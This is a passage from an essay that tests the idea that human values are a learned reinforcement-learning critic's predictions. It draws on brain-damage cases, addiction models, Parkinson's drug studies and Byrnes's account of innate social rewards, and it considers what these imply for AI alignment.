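Elliot had grown up with an undamaged brain, but in 1999 Damasio and others at the University of Iowa described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. One was run over by a vehicle at 15 months and seemed to recover within days. By age three she hardly responded to punishment. As a teenager she stole from her family and from shops, lied constantly and attacked people. The other had a tumour removed at three months. He had mild difficulties in his first years at school, but as a young man he ran up large debts, committed petty thefts and sometimes assaulted people.

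Neither patient showed any guilt. Both had normal intelligence. They came from stable homes with educated parents, and their siblings were well adjusted, so their upbringing is an unlikely explanation.

In the gambling task, like patients injured as adults, they stayed with the bad decks and did not sweat before choosing them, although a loud noise made them sweat normally. But they did much worse than Elliot in the moral interview. They reasoned mainly about how to avoid punishment, as ten-year-olds typically do, and could think of few ways to settle a conflict between people. The same researchers had studied more than 25 people injured as adults, who generally did not steal or attack anyone, and whose behavior mostly hurt their own lives.

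A critic offers a natural explanation. Normally, a parent's scolding teaches the critic to predict a low value for hitting and stealing, and over the years the child builds a moral outlook from such lessons. If the critic does not work, the scolding is still unpleasant but changes little. Someone injured at 35 has already learned these lessons. The Iowa researchers similarly suggested that the early injury might have destroyed a control over reward and punishment that this kind of learning depends on.

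But the two patients also failed a puzzle that requires planning several moves ahead, so they may have had a wider problem with learning rules. The second patient's damage was confined to the right side and extended well beyond the ventromedial area. A child others avoid also has fewer chances to learn how to treat people, so some of the later problems could have resulted from the earlier ones.

In *Arrested development* (2014), Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues found the same contrast in moral judgement. They described situations in which a person could gain something by breaking a moral rule or physically hurting someone. Patients injured during development approved of such acts more often than healthy people did, while patients injured as adults rejected them, as healthy people did.

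Very few patients have injuries like these. Boes (2011) called cases of early damage to this area "vanishingly rare" and knew of only a few reports of adults who had it and one article about children. Even when the damage happened in adulthood, most studies describe one person or a group of fewer than ten. The 1999 and 2014 studies both came from Iowa, so they may include some of the same patients.

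*Early bilateral and massive compromise of the frontal lobes* also complicates the picture. It describes GC, an eight-year-old who had lost nearly all function in both frontal lobes but whose social and emotional abilities were largely intact. Other brain areas may have taken over the lost functions, or GC may have been too young for the problems to show, since the Iowa patient with the tumour had only mild difficulties at that age.

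### Pushing a man off a bridge

Patients injured as adults judge some moral questions differently from other people. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people say that pushing him would be wrong. Michael Koenigs and colleagues reported in 2007 that patients with ventromedial damage were more willing than others to approve of such acts. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* cites two further studies with similar results. It adds that healthy people who sweat more when considering such a dilemma are less likely to approve of the harm, and that the patients do not have this response before they approve.

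Sotala had listed the link between low emotion and utilitarian judgement as a result his framework would have failed to predict. In 2013, the psychologist Fiery Cushman proposed an explanation based on the difference between model-free and model-based choice. On his account, people judge an act partly by working out its consequences and partly by a value they have learned to attach to the act itself. Over a lifetime, shoving people leads to tears, anger and punishment, so the act acquires a low predicted value, which comes to mind even when shoving would save lives.

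Suppose a person counts each life as 1 and adds the two kinds of value together. Pushing the man saves a net four lives, worth 4. If pushing has a learned value of −6, the total is −2 and the person refuses. If they could instead save the five by pulling a lever that diverts the trolley towards one man, the total would be about 4, because they have not learned a negative value for pulling levers. This would explain why many people who refuse to push the man would pull the lever. If brain damage weakened the learned value of pushing from −6 to −1, the total for pushing would rise to 3 and the patient would approve.

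Cushman and colleagues had earlier asked people to act out violence that could not hurt anyone, such as firing a fake gun at the experimenter. This produced a stronger stress response than watching someone else do it. The participants knew that nobody would be hurt, so the consequences alone do not explain the response, but a value attached to the act would.

This is one of the better examples of a moral value that a critic could have produced, but the learned value explains only the reluctance to push. The wish to save five strangers must have another source. A critic might have learned that wish too, but Cushman's account does not depend on it.

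The patients also don't fit the account perfectly. A later study found that they were more willing than other people to approve of indirect harm too, such as harming a relative to save strangers. If they had lost only an aversion to acts like pushing, they should have differed most from other people when the harm was direct. They may also have lost some of their horror at the outcome.

*Prefrontal Damage Impairs Judgment of Intent* (2010) extended the finding to cases without a dilemma. Patients judged failed attempts at murder more leniently than other people did. A weaker aversion to one kind of physical act can't easily explain this leniency. So brain damage in adulthood does impair some moral judgement, although the patients apparently still reject selfish harm.

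### Stating a value without acting on it

Elliot could explain why stealing is wrong, and his answers about what he would do matched the researchers' own. If his critic no longer worked, those answers cannot have been its current output. This is a problem for the second statement in the claim, that people's preferences are what the critic produces.

A defender of the critic theory could say that Elliot learned his values through the critic before the tumour, and that other parts of his brain stored them as knowledge. The cases of patients injured in infancy support this, because those patients seem never to have acquired the knowledge. But then some values that people endorse are no longer in the critic, even if they came from it.

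Alternatively, Elliot may have known what people value without valuing it himself, like someone who can explain the rules of a religion they have left. In that case, he had lost his values. His calm about his divorces and bankruptcy suggests that he minded very little when he failed by his own standards. But on this view, what people say about their values is poor evidence of what they value, including when they say they value freedom.

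Ventromedial damage impairs more than a critic. In a review of patients with this damage, Schneider and Koenigs (2017) list problems with imagining the future and what might have been, recognising emotions, empathy and memory, as well as with value-based decisions. A patient who cannot vividly imagine being poor may invest recklessly because their world model is faulty, even if their critic would have scored poverty very low. The cases support Sutskever's view that intelligence and factual knowledge are not enough to make someone act sensibly. They are weaker evidence that emotion is the missing part, and they do not show that evolution hard-coded values.

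Elliot would also have passed many of the tests that someone might use to check whether an AI system has good values. He answered questions about dilemmas well, foresaw consequences and gave mature reasons. The researchers learned far more from his record at work and at home, where he had to choose repeatedly and deal with the results.

The cases of brain damage in infancy suggest that a learner may need a working evaluator while it acquires its values. An AI system might not need one to acquire values if it can learn moral rules from text, and Sutskever allowed that training on enough text might also produce an evaluator. But a system that had learned only the rules could be like Elliot, able to say what is right but unable to use that knowledge when choosing.

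## Heroin, cocaine and Parkinson's drugs

Elliot could explain what a sensible person would do and then fail to do it, whereas addicts often work hard for something they say they don't value. Addictive drugs also raise dopamine, the signal that is supposed to train the critic, so they show what happens to human wants when something interferes with that signal.

### The heroin objection

A commenter on Herd's post offered heroin as a counterexample. Heroin would greatly excite the commenter's reward system, but they neither seek it nor plan to, so it would be wrong to say they prefer it. So we can't tell what someone values from what would excite their reward system.

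Herd replied in the comments on *Human preferences as RL critic values* that his critic is in charge when he decides against heroin. He expects that using it would lead to stealing and squalor, which his critic scores very low. Suppose it gives the high a predicted value of 5 and the consequences −12. The total is −7, so he rejects the plan. But a critic can score only what comes to mind, and Herd accepts that someone who doesn't think of the consequences will decide based on the prediction that heroin will be wonderful, which is 5 in this example.

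Some treatments for addiction seem to work by getting people to think about their future. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) describes studies in which drug users imagined specific events in their own future. The users then discounted delayed rewards less and used fewer drugs, although researchers don't yet know whether the change in discounting caused the drop in drug use.

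The commenter was not persuaded. They saw avoiding heroin as a learned behaviour. Their critic had trained it during a life without heroin, and it contradicts what the critic would do if they tried the drug. Someone who studied only their reward circuitry would conclude that heroin was excellent. In the commenter's view, the actor stores the fact that they don't value heroin, and would also store the new preference if they became addicted. Herd thought that both the actor and the critic would store it, and that the critic probably learns faster.

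The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because "reward system" can mean the reward function or the critic. If the commenter took heroin, the innate reward would be very high, since the drug activates receptors that evolved for the brain's own opioids. But their critic has not been trained on that reward, so its prediction has to come from what they have heard about heroin and from its scores for familiar things such as illness and debt. After a month of heroin use, it would predict something very different. The example is therefore consistent with people valuing what their critics predict now. It refutes the idea that people value whatever their reward function would reward, which neither Sotala nor Herd proposed.

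There is also disagreement about where the brain stores the refusal. If it is mostly a habit of the actor, such as dropping the thought of heroin as soon as it arises, an engineer who inspected only the critic would miss it. The commenter conceded that the critic's estimate might fairly represent how good things seem to a person at a given moment, but thought this was surprisingly little help in aligning AI. A critic starts out with very little information, so it can only nudge a child towards experiences that may be instructive. The commenter compared these nudges to a trail of breadcrumbs, and said they did not evolve to be valued for their own sake. Herd agreed that critics start out with little information, and said this was why it mattered whether engineers could reprogram one after the rest of the system had learned enough.

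Herd's reply depends heavily on heroin ruining lives. If people were offered a free lifetime supply of heroin that caused no illness, withdrawal or poverty, a critic that predicted reward accurately should rate a life on it very highly. Yet many people would probably still refuse it. A defender could answer that their critics have only learned about heroin that ruins lives, and can't easily disregard that learning. But then the refusal is based on a prediction that is wrong in the imagined case, and people with better-informed critics would no longer value refusing the drug.

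### A prediction error that never reaches zero

Seventeen years before that review, Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), had described how a drug could corrupt a critic's predictions. An ordinary reward stops producing an error once the critic predicts it correctly, but cocaine raises dopamine chemically, whether or not the user was expecting it. If dopamine carries the prediction error, every dose seems better than expected. For a delay of one step, Redish's formula for the error is:

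δ = max{γ[r + V(s′)] − V(s) + D, D}

D is the size of the dopamine surge the drug causes, and "max" selects the larger of the two quantities in the braces, so the error never falls below D. Unlike the earlier formula, this one discounts the reward, but this makes no difference if γ is 1.

Suppose a drug gives a reward of 1 and a surge of 0.2, the learning rate is 0.5, and nothing of value follows. For comparison, suppose a food gives the same reward but no surge.

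| Number of uses | Error on the latest use of the drug | Predicted value of the drug | Predicted value of the food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.05 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.15 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.969 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.75 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 10.75 | 1 |

On the fourth use, the first quantity in the braces is 1 − 1.05 + 0.2 = 0.15, so the minimum of 0.2 applies instead. The minimum makes the predicted value grow without limit, because every later use adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If the surge were simply added to the ordinary error, with no minimum, the value would stop rising at 1.2, because 1 − 1.2 + 0.2 = 0.

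In Redish's simulations the surge was only 0.025, for a reward of 1. A large enough alternative reward could draw the simulated users away from the drug, but it worked less well after 750 choices than after 250. Redish thought this might explain why paying people to stay off cocaine helps, but only up to a point. Raising the cost also reduced drug use, though only about half as steeply as it reduced the pursuit of ordinary rewards.

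Redish thought it highly unlikely that the values in a real brain would grow without limit, because the brain adapts to repeated doses. When he made dopamine 1% less effective after each dose, the values stayed finite and the simulated users behaved much the same.

In the 1980s the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that addiction could be rational, with addicts maximising their own utility over time. Redish's addict instead eventually turns down larger rewards for a smaller one, because the critic's predictions are wrong. After 100 uses in the example, the critic predicts more than ten times the reward the drug provides. Anyone who identifies values with the critic's output has to say either that the addict now values the drug ten times as much as the food, or that some of the critic's outputs are errors and don't count as values.

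### Tests in rats

Redish's model predicts that cocaine should prevent blocking, the effect that Steinberg and colleagues used in their laser experiment. The error would never reach zero with cocaine as the reward, so a rat that already expected cocaine after a tone should still learn about a light added to the tone. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this in 2007 and found ordinary blocking with cocaine.

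As Redish recounts, a second experiment also went against his model. In *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010) trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. On Redish's model, the remaining lever should have kept gaining value, since even a small dose causes a surge.

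Redish's formula also mishandles punishment. If a new user gets an electric shock worth −5 with the first dose, the error is still 0.2, so the drug becomes more attractive. Keramati and Gutkin (2013), in *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit*, point out that real animals become insensitive to such punishment only after prolonged drug use. Their own model adds the surge to the error without setting a minimum, so predicted values level off and blocking can occur. The evidence from ordinary rats makes a critic that overrates cocaine by a limited amount more plausible than one whose estimate rises indefinitely.

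But most rats that take drugs do not become addicted, and neither do most people. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders*, tested whether Redish's prediction held for only some animals. All their rats showed blocking with food, and most showed it with nicotine, but those that responded most strongly to nicotine did not, as Redish had predicted. This partly rescues the model, although it is one study of a subgroup and one drug. The review *Disordered gambling* describes the results of tests in humans as more equivocal.

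Even measuring how much a rat values cocaine is difficult. In one common method, the first dose requires one press of a lever, the second requires two, the third four, and so on. Rats will press more times for cocaine than for saccharin in this test. But Serge Ahmed's laboratory found that the same rats reliably chose saccharin when offered both. Redish suggests that the two tests engage different decision systems, which value cocaine differently.

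*Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* offers a simpler explanation. Cocaine is a stimulant, so rats with several doses in their bodies may press more for anything. When the researchers imposed a ten-minute wait after each reward, the number of presses rats would make for a dose of cocaine fell to about the number they would make for sweet water, which did not change. Anyone who had inferred the critic's output from the number of presses would have got the rats' preferences backwards.

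### Gambling and shopping on Parkinson's drugs

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons. Doctors treat it with levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, or with dopamine agonists, which act directly on dopamine receptors. Some patients on these drugs develop new compulsions.

*Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (Daniel Weintraub and colleagues, 2010) assessed 3,090 patients and found problem gambling in 5.0%, compulsive buying in 5.7%, compulsive sexual behaviour in 3.5% and binge eating in 4.3%. At least one of the four was present in 13.6% of patients. The rate was 17.1% among patients taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9% among the others. Many patients in the second group took levodopa, another dopamine drug, which was also associated with a higher rate.

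The researchers assessed each patient only once, so their cross-sectional study can show that compulsions are more common among people on agonists, but not whether the drug or the compulsion came first. Doctors tend to give agonists to younger patients, who may be more prone to gambling anyway, and statistical adjustment can account only for the differences that researchers measured. Doctors have described patients whose gambling began after they started an agonist and stopped after they came off it, which makes it much more likely that the drugs cause some of these cases. Still, more than four in five patients on agonists in the study had none of the four compulsions.

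These drugs act for hours, so they don't produce a burst of dopamine at each win, as Redish's model would require. They might instead mask the dips in dopamine that follow losses. Suppose a bet wins 1 half the time and loses 1.2 otherwise. An ordinary critic would settle on a predicted value of about −0.1, and the gambler would stop. If the drug halved every negative error, the prediction would settle at about 0.27, and the same losing bet would look attractive. In 2007 Redish and colleagues proposed another way that losses could stop discouraging a gambler. Their simulated gamblers learned from wins but attributed losses to a different kind of situation, as a real gambler might explain away a bad night.

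Alternatively, the drug could increase the pull of a cue at the moment of choice, like the factor κ in the salt experiment. If the drug distorts learning, the compulsion should take time to develop and may persist for a while after treatment stops. If it increases the pull directly, the compulsion should come and go with the dose. A survey that assesses patients only once can't distinguish between these explanations.

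On either explanation, a change to the dopamine system changes how some people spend their money and time, which supports the claim that a critic governs behaviour. The evidence is weaker for abstract values, because gambling, shopping, sex and food offer quick rewards, and the researchers did not ask whether patients had become more devoted to honesty or freedom.

### Wanting without liking

A patient who can't stop gambling may not enjoy it much. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson (not the Robinson of the salt experiment) separated the pull of a reward from the enjoyment of it in rats by watching their faces, which show pleasure and disgust at tastes. According to Redish, changing the rats' dopamine affected how strongly a reward reinforced their behaviour but not how much pleasure their faces showed. Changing their opioid signals did affect the pleasure. Berridge and Robinson concluded that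 dopamine drives the pull, which they called "wanting", and that the enjoyment, or "liking", depends on something else. In older studies, people with electrodes in their brains did not always find the most reinforcing stimulation the most pleasant.

Redish's 2004 model has a similar gap. In the table, the reward from the drug stays at 1 while the predicted value rises to 10.75. Redish regarded predicted value as closer to wanting than to liking, because it guides decisions.

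This is a problem for the claim that human values come from a critic. Most of the evidence for a critic concerns dopamine, and therefore wanting. But people can intensely want things they don't value. Keramati and Gutkin note that in controlled experiments, addicts work hard for drugs they rate fairly low. Sotala avoided this problem by connecting values with liking, but that makes the dopamine recordings much less relevant to his version of the claim. Liking can't be the whole answer either, because someone may thoroughly enjoy heroin and still wish they had never tried it.

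### Wanting not to want

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict, who craves a drug but wants the craving not to determine what they do. He called a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. He contrasted this addict with one who has the same craving but doesn't care which of their desires they act on.

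Keramati and Gutkin's model partly explains the unwilling addict. It has a hierarchy of critics, from abstract plans such as "get the drug" down to individual movements. Each level learns partly from the one above, and the drug adds a little to the value each time the value passes down a level. Suppose a drug brings a reward of 10 and a punishment of 16, so its value at the top level is −6. If the drug adds 2 at each step down, its values at the next four levels are −4, −2, 0 and 2. The person judges that taking the drug is bad while their lowest-level habits favour it.

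The level with the most certain estimates controls behaviour. Early in drug use this is an abstract level, so punishment can still deter the user. After long practice, habits take over. The model would also explain relapse, because abstaining could leave the low-level values intact. These results come from a simulation rather than recordings of addicts. The model's clearest untested prediction is that, if punishment follows cocaine after long training, dopamine responses to the cocaine cue will fall below baseline in the ventral striatum but stay above it in the dorsolateral striatum.

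The way people discount delayed rewards could produce a similar conflict over time. People and other animals often discount a reward roughly by dividing it by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 per day, a cigarette is worth 4, and the benefit of refusing it is worth 10 but comes three days later. When the cigarette is in the smoker's hand, smoking scores 4 and refusing scores 10/4 = 2.5. Ten days beforehand, smoking scores 4/11 (about 0.36) and refusing scores 10/14 (about 0.71), so the smoker has a good reason to make sure no cigarette will be available. Redish's 2004 model produces this kind of discounting by adding up several critics with different discount factors, like the two described earlier that could explain the smoker's conflict.

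The conflicts described so far are over whether to take the drug, whereas a second-order desire is about the craving itself. A critic could probably produce such a desire too. If a person's world model includes the idea of "me craving heroin", and cravings have repeatedly led to misery, the critic can learn to give that idea a low predicted value. The person would then favour plans that weaken the craving, such as joining a treatment programme. If this is right, addicts whose cravings have done them little harm should be less likely to want to lose them, which researchers could test.

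It is harder to explain why we say that the wish to be free of heroin represents the addict's values better than the craving does. The size of the scores can't explain this, since the craving may have the larger one. Persistence despite serious harm can't explain it either. Redish mentions the poet Osip Mandelstam, who went on writing after Stalin had him imprisoned for it. A graph of his effort against the harm he suffered for writing might look much like an addict's. Presumably the difference is that he had no wish to stop wanting to write.

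A critic theorist could add a rule that a want counts as a value only if the person's critic also scores having that want highly. This rule handles Mandelstam and the unwilling addict, but it doesn't explain why the second score should override the first. Severe depression might train someone's critic to give a low score to loving their children, because love now seems like a source of guilt. Few people would say that this person no longer values their children. To explain why, we seem to need something beyond another learned score, such as an account of which experiences are a fair basis for judging one's own wants.

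Second-order desires also need some way to affect behaviour. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Choice and Compulsion*, argue that people have little deliberate control over their dopamine system but may still control how it influences their actions. They compare this to an illusion, which people can't choose to stop seeing but can decide not to act on. If Holton and Berridge are right, a person's values depend partly on how they respond to their wants, and an engineer who raised the score for "not craving heroin" would also have to give the system some way to resist the craving.

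## Byrnes's account: innate rewards train the critic

Several of the earlier difficulties depended on which rewards are innate. Sotala's framework could explain almost any value by adding another reward to the list, and Herd did not know whether people are born wanting approval or learn to want it. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has tried to work out which social rewards are innate and how a brain could compute them. In his account, as in Herd's, a critic learns over a lifetime, but innate circuits can override it.

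Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls this account a "remarkable synthesis". Its author is not neutral, having proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specialised training signals into the brain. Byrnes presents most of the account as his current beliefs rather than the consensus of neuroscientists.

### One decision, step by step

In *Two subsystems*, part of his online series on brain-like AI, Byrnes divides the brain according to whether its parts learn from scratch. The Learning Subsystem makes up over 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, the striatum and the amygdala. It starts life knowing nothing, like an untrained neural network. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that genes specify in some detail. The two make decisions together:

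1. The cortex settles on a thought. It does the work of both the actor and the world model. The senses limit what it can think, so someone at a desk in Boston can imagine scuba-diving but can't believe that she is under water.
2. Thought Assessors score the thought. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of these learned predictors, each for a different signal, such as a sweet taste or tears. The main one acts as the critic and predicts how good the thought is overall.
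3. The Steering Subsystem combines these scores with its own information about things like hunger and pain, and produces a verdict on the thought. It can accept the critic's score, override it or settle somewhere in between.
4. A good verdict keeps the thought going, and the thought can then control the muscles. A bad verdict ends it, and the cortex produces another.
5. The verdict also corrects the critic. Other signals correct the other Assessors, as the taste buds do for the one that predicts sweetness.

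The scores are necessary because innate circuits cannot interpret a thought about, say, a particular café. They can use a prediction of sweetness, because sweetness means the same thing in every human brain.

Suppose a woman leaving work thinks of going to the gym, then of going to a café instead. The example below uses invented numbers, a learning rate of 0.5, and a single score for the café throughout.

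| What happens | Critic's score | What the innate circuits do | Verdict | Critic's score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks of the gym | 0.4 | Accept the score | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| She thinks of the café | 0.5 | Average it with 0.9, because she is hungry and an Assessor predicts cake | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| She eats a stale cake there | 0.6 | Override it | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The critic scores the café at 0.7 and the gym at 0.4, so the café is chosen. After the stale cake, the critic gives both the same score, and the Assessor for sweetness also predicts less sweetness from the café.

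On Byrnes's account, a thought involves most of the cortex, so she has to consider the options one at a time. He cites hippocampal recordings in which rats at a fork in a maze seemed to imagine each path in turn.

The critic predicts the verdict a fraction of a second ahead. When the innate circuits accept its scores, that verdict is the critic's own next score. Predicted value therefore moves backwards from the cake to the café door and then to the idea of going, much as it moved from the food to the light in the earlier example.

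The verdict, which Byrnes calls valence, mixes reward and predicted value. This complicates the claim that human values are a critic's output. When the innate circuits pass on the critic's score, the claim is nearly right, because only the learned part of the brain guides the choice. When they override it, as they apparently did in the rats that craved salt, the critic may predict the opposite of what the animal wants. Byrnes thinks the critic is especially important in long-term planning, so abstract values may depend on it more than hunger does.

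A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Social agency*, questions whether such decisions involve planning. Byrnes had used his own wish for a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake, as an example of a goal that leads to plans. The post suggests that he had merely learned from other people to associate thinking about food with ordering it. In that case a habit would explain his behaviour without a world model. The example can't distinguish the two explanations, since both predict that he orders the cake. A better test would be a situation in which the usual way of getting cake no longer works.

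### What genes cannot point to

A genome can specify a liking for sugar much more easily than a liking for freedom. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that the same difficulty applies to most learned concepts. Engineers can examine every connection in a trained neural network and still struggle to find where it represents trees, and the genome has to specify the brain's wiring before the brain has learned anything. Turner inferred that genes can't make people afraid of death through a circuit that detects thoughts about death, and that the same is true of many other values and biases.

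Yet people nearly everywhere care about their friends and their social standing. In his interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever wondered how evolution could have produced these desires. He found it easy to see how evolution could make people want food that smells good, since a smell is a chemical that the nose detects. But no sense organ detects good standing, so the brain has to work it out from many pieces of information. He felt strongly that such desires are innate, and said they seem to have evolved recently and quickly.

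Sutskever had considered one possible answer, that evolution specified a location in the brain and made activity there rewarding. This might work because neurons mostly communicate with their neighbours, so those that work on the same task end up together, and the resulting brain regions are in roughly the same place in most people.

Patel objected that in people born blind, other senses take over the visual part of the cortex, and he doubted that these people lose any desires as a result. Sutskever agreed and thought that children who have half their brain removed were even stronger evidence against his own idea, because all the usual regions then develop in the remaining half. If regions can move that far, their location isn't fixed. He concluded that his answer was wrong and said he knew of no good alternative.

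The surgical cases don't rule out that genes specify a matching location on each side. But Byrnes points out that a location would not be precise enough. It might distinguish sights from sounds, but people react very differently to hearing that Xiu finds them cute and hearing that Fang does, even though both involve the same kinds of information in the same regions.

Sutskever also pointed out that people with all sorts of mental conditions still care about their social standing. That fits an innate desire, but also Herd's suggestion that children learn to value approval, since they would learn this in almost any childhood.

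### Reading other people's feelings

Byrnes (2024), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, proposes that the brain uses a person's own feelings to recognise other people's. This process starts with detectors simple enough for genes to specify. Nearly all animals treat members of their own species differently from everything else, and Byrnes thinks circuits in the human brainstem respond to faces, voices and ways of walking. These detectors make mistakes, as a spider detector might respond to a centipede. Each detector can switch on a signal that means, roughly, "I am thinking of a person". Learned predictors later switch this signal on even when the person is absent.

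The predictors have to learn from the right experiences. If a spider runs past while someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift, a simple learner might associate the fright with Taylor Swift. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem prevents this by drawing the person's attention to the spider and letting the predictor learn only from what the person is then looking at.

The cortex forms concepts of the body's states, such as tension. Another predictor learns which of these concepts go with real tension, and feedback from the body corrects its errors. When the signal for a person comes on, the brain stops attending to its own body for a fraction of a second. During that time, the concepts of the body's states can reflect the other person, whom the cortex is representing.

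Suppose Zoe, your boss, walks in looking tense. This activates your concept of tension, and the predictor that learned from your own tension responds. Because the signal for a person is also on, the innate circuits can use that response as information about Zoe. Genes don't have to specify what a tense face looks like, because you learned that yourself.

A different predictor, which relies on what you see, may have learned that conversations with Zoe make you tense. The two predictions can conflict, for example when Zoe is relaxed and you are not. On this account, social instincts can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel. If you realise that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, your innate circuits can't use that information, because they have no representation of saxophones.

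### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

An innate rule could then convert Zoe's feelings into reward or punishment for you. Byrnes's rule also depends on whether you regard her as a friend or an enemy, and on your level of arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. In a simple version, the three are multiplied together:

reward = arousal × friendship × the other person's apparent pleasure

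If a friend (1) gets news that clearly upsets her (−0.8), and your arousal is 0.5, your reward is −0.4. If she were an enemy (−1), your reward would be 0.4, and you would enjoy her bad news. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes calls the friendly version Sympathy Reward and the hostile one Schadenfreude Reward.

Approval Reward comes from the same circuit, which eye contact activates strongly. Someone who makes eye contact with you is usually thinking about you, so the pleasure or displeasure the circuit detects at that moment is likely to be about you. After enough of these moments, your critic assigns a high predicted value to whatever makes other people pleased with you. This falls between Herd's two options because the reward is innate but the concept of approval is learned.

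The rule also explains why some people's approval matters more than others'. Byrnes at first thought people crave the approval of those they admire, but *Neuroscience of human social instincts* replaces admiration with arousal. His example is his nine-year-old son, who works hard to make his parents laugh but hardly cared when a four-year-old idolised him.

Imagining an admired friend watching you return a lost wallet can bring some of the reward that the friend's real approval would. Byrnes thinks pride and self-image develop this way. He therefore explains hunger strikes differently from Herd and Montague. In his account, the striker's wish for freedom also comes from innate drives, which compete with hunger. If pride in holding out is rewarding every day, the striker's critic need not be hugely wrong about future reward.

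He also has an explanation for why a hunger striker is likely to make plans and commitments in support of freedom but not eating. People strongly associate thoughts about themselves with thoughts about how others see them. Making a promise or planning to resist temptation requires thinking about oneself, so it brings in pride and shame, which support the desire for freedom but not the desire to eat. The same could be true of an addict who plans to enter treatment. This would explain why some wants have more influence over people's plans, but it doesn't show that those wants are better. Someone whose friends all admired heavy drinking might feel proud of drinking and ashamed of wanting to stop.

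Byrnes argues more generally that innate drives must be behind every value. If someone wants freedom because it leads to something else, one can ask why they want that, and the answers must eventually end with something that simply feels good or bad. He adds that a learning program whose reward is always zero would never start fighting for justice. This is a good argument that learning needs some source of reward, but it doesn't show that the source is this particular circuit.

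### How much of this has been tested

Byrnes describes the two-subsystem division, the innate detectors, and the predictors as "rock-solid in my mind". He is fairly confident about how the brain reads other people's feelings. He calls his account of specific social instincts, including the circuit behind sympathy and approval, much more speculative and oversimplified at best. The third version of the account, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), is still a preprint.

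Nobody has identified the signal for thinking of a person. Byrnes tentatively guesses that it is in the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus. Researchers could look for it by tracing the outputs of the brainstem's face detector and testing each destination. He also hopes for a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain, which he thinks is years rather than decades away.

Some experiments show that rats help each other flexibly. In one, rats chose the maze arm that benefited another rat. In another, they freed a trapped rat, but only if they were friendly towards it. Byrnes accepts that a simpler mechanism could explain both results, such as an innate liking for the squeaks of a happy rat.

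Differences between people are harder to explain this way. If a single circuit produces both sympathy and the desire for approval, the two should be strong or weak together, but Byrnes has the impression that they vary fairly independently. He answers that the balance between them depends on when the circuit is active. Someone who hardly notices people across a room but responds to eye contact will mainly learn to want approval. Someone who finds eye contact overwhelming and avoids it, as many autistic people do, may develop ordinary sympathy and a weak desire for approval.

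This answer could explain almost any combination of the two traits after the fact, so testing it requires predictions made in advance. Byrnes predicted that people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, should care more about status relative to compassion, but he had not checked this and did not consider it a strong prediction.

### Why evolution would supply rewards

If Turner is right, evolution could not have specified most values directly. Rewards can also be more useful than finished goals. Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto, whose simulations had shown why play might be rewarding, distinguished fitness from reward. Fitness determines which reward functions survive, but the agent learns only from reward. They searched for the reward functions that produced the fittest learners.

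In one simulated world, food and water were in different corners, and an agent could not eat while it was thirsty. Only time without hunger counted towards fitness. The best reward function still gave a lower reward for being hungry and thirsty than for being hungry alone, because that taught the agent to drink before looking for food. An agent born with a fixed route to the food would have failed whenever the food was in another corner.

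Human cultures differ from one another much more than the corners of a grid do. A genome that made people value skill with a spear would be of little use in a society where people work as accountants, but through Approval Reward a child can learn to value whatever skills the adults around them admire. Patel made a similar point about the desire for a successful partner, since the brain can learn what counts as success. Sutskever suggested that because emotions are simple, they have remained useful in a world very unlike the one they evolved in. But hunger, if it counts as an emotion, guides people badly where food is abundant.

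Byrnes adds that social animals have fixed behaviours for helping and attacking each other. If such behaviour is worth having when fixed, it should also be worth having in the more flexible form that learning allows. Both forms could have evolved. A learned desire for approval can exist alongside an innate fear of snakes or aversion to incest, so the argument doesn't show that every value is learned.

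### Are human values heritable?

In 2022 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller raised a different objection, against shard theory, another account in which people learn their values from reward. Studies of twins and adopted children find that genes account for a substantial share of the differences between people in political attitudes, religiousness and many other values. Miller thought this was hard to reconcile with a theory in which genes provide only a few crude rewards and the rest comes from experience.

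Byrnes accepts that genes influence values, and he attributes this influence to the strength of innate drives. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* states that genes are a big part of what determines adult motivations, and that personality differs partly because innate drives vary in strength between people. Suppose one pair of identical twins gets a reward of 0.8 from a friend's approval and another pair gets 0.2. Even if all four grow up in separate homes, the twins in the first pair will probably care more about fitting in than the twins in the second. A survey would then find that respect for tradition is heritable, even though no gene specifies it.

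The reply works because heritability measures how much of the variation in a population is associated with genetic differences, not how directly the genes act. A love of basketball could be heritable because genes affect height and tall children tend to win. So heritability alone can't distinguish genes that specify values from genes that adjust rewards.

If genes only adjust rewards, differences in the strength of a few drives should explain most of the heritable differences in values, and the same genes should lead to different values in different cultures. For example, a strong desire for approval might make someone devout in a religious village and scornful of religion in a university department. If researchers found genes that made people favour one specific doctrine wherever they grew up, that would count against the reply.

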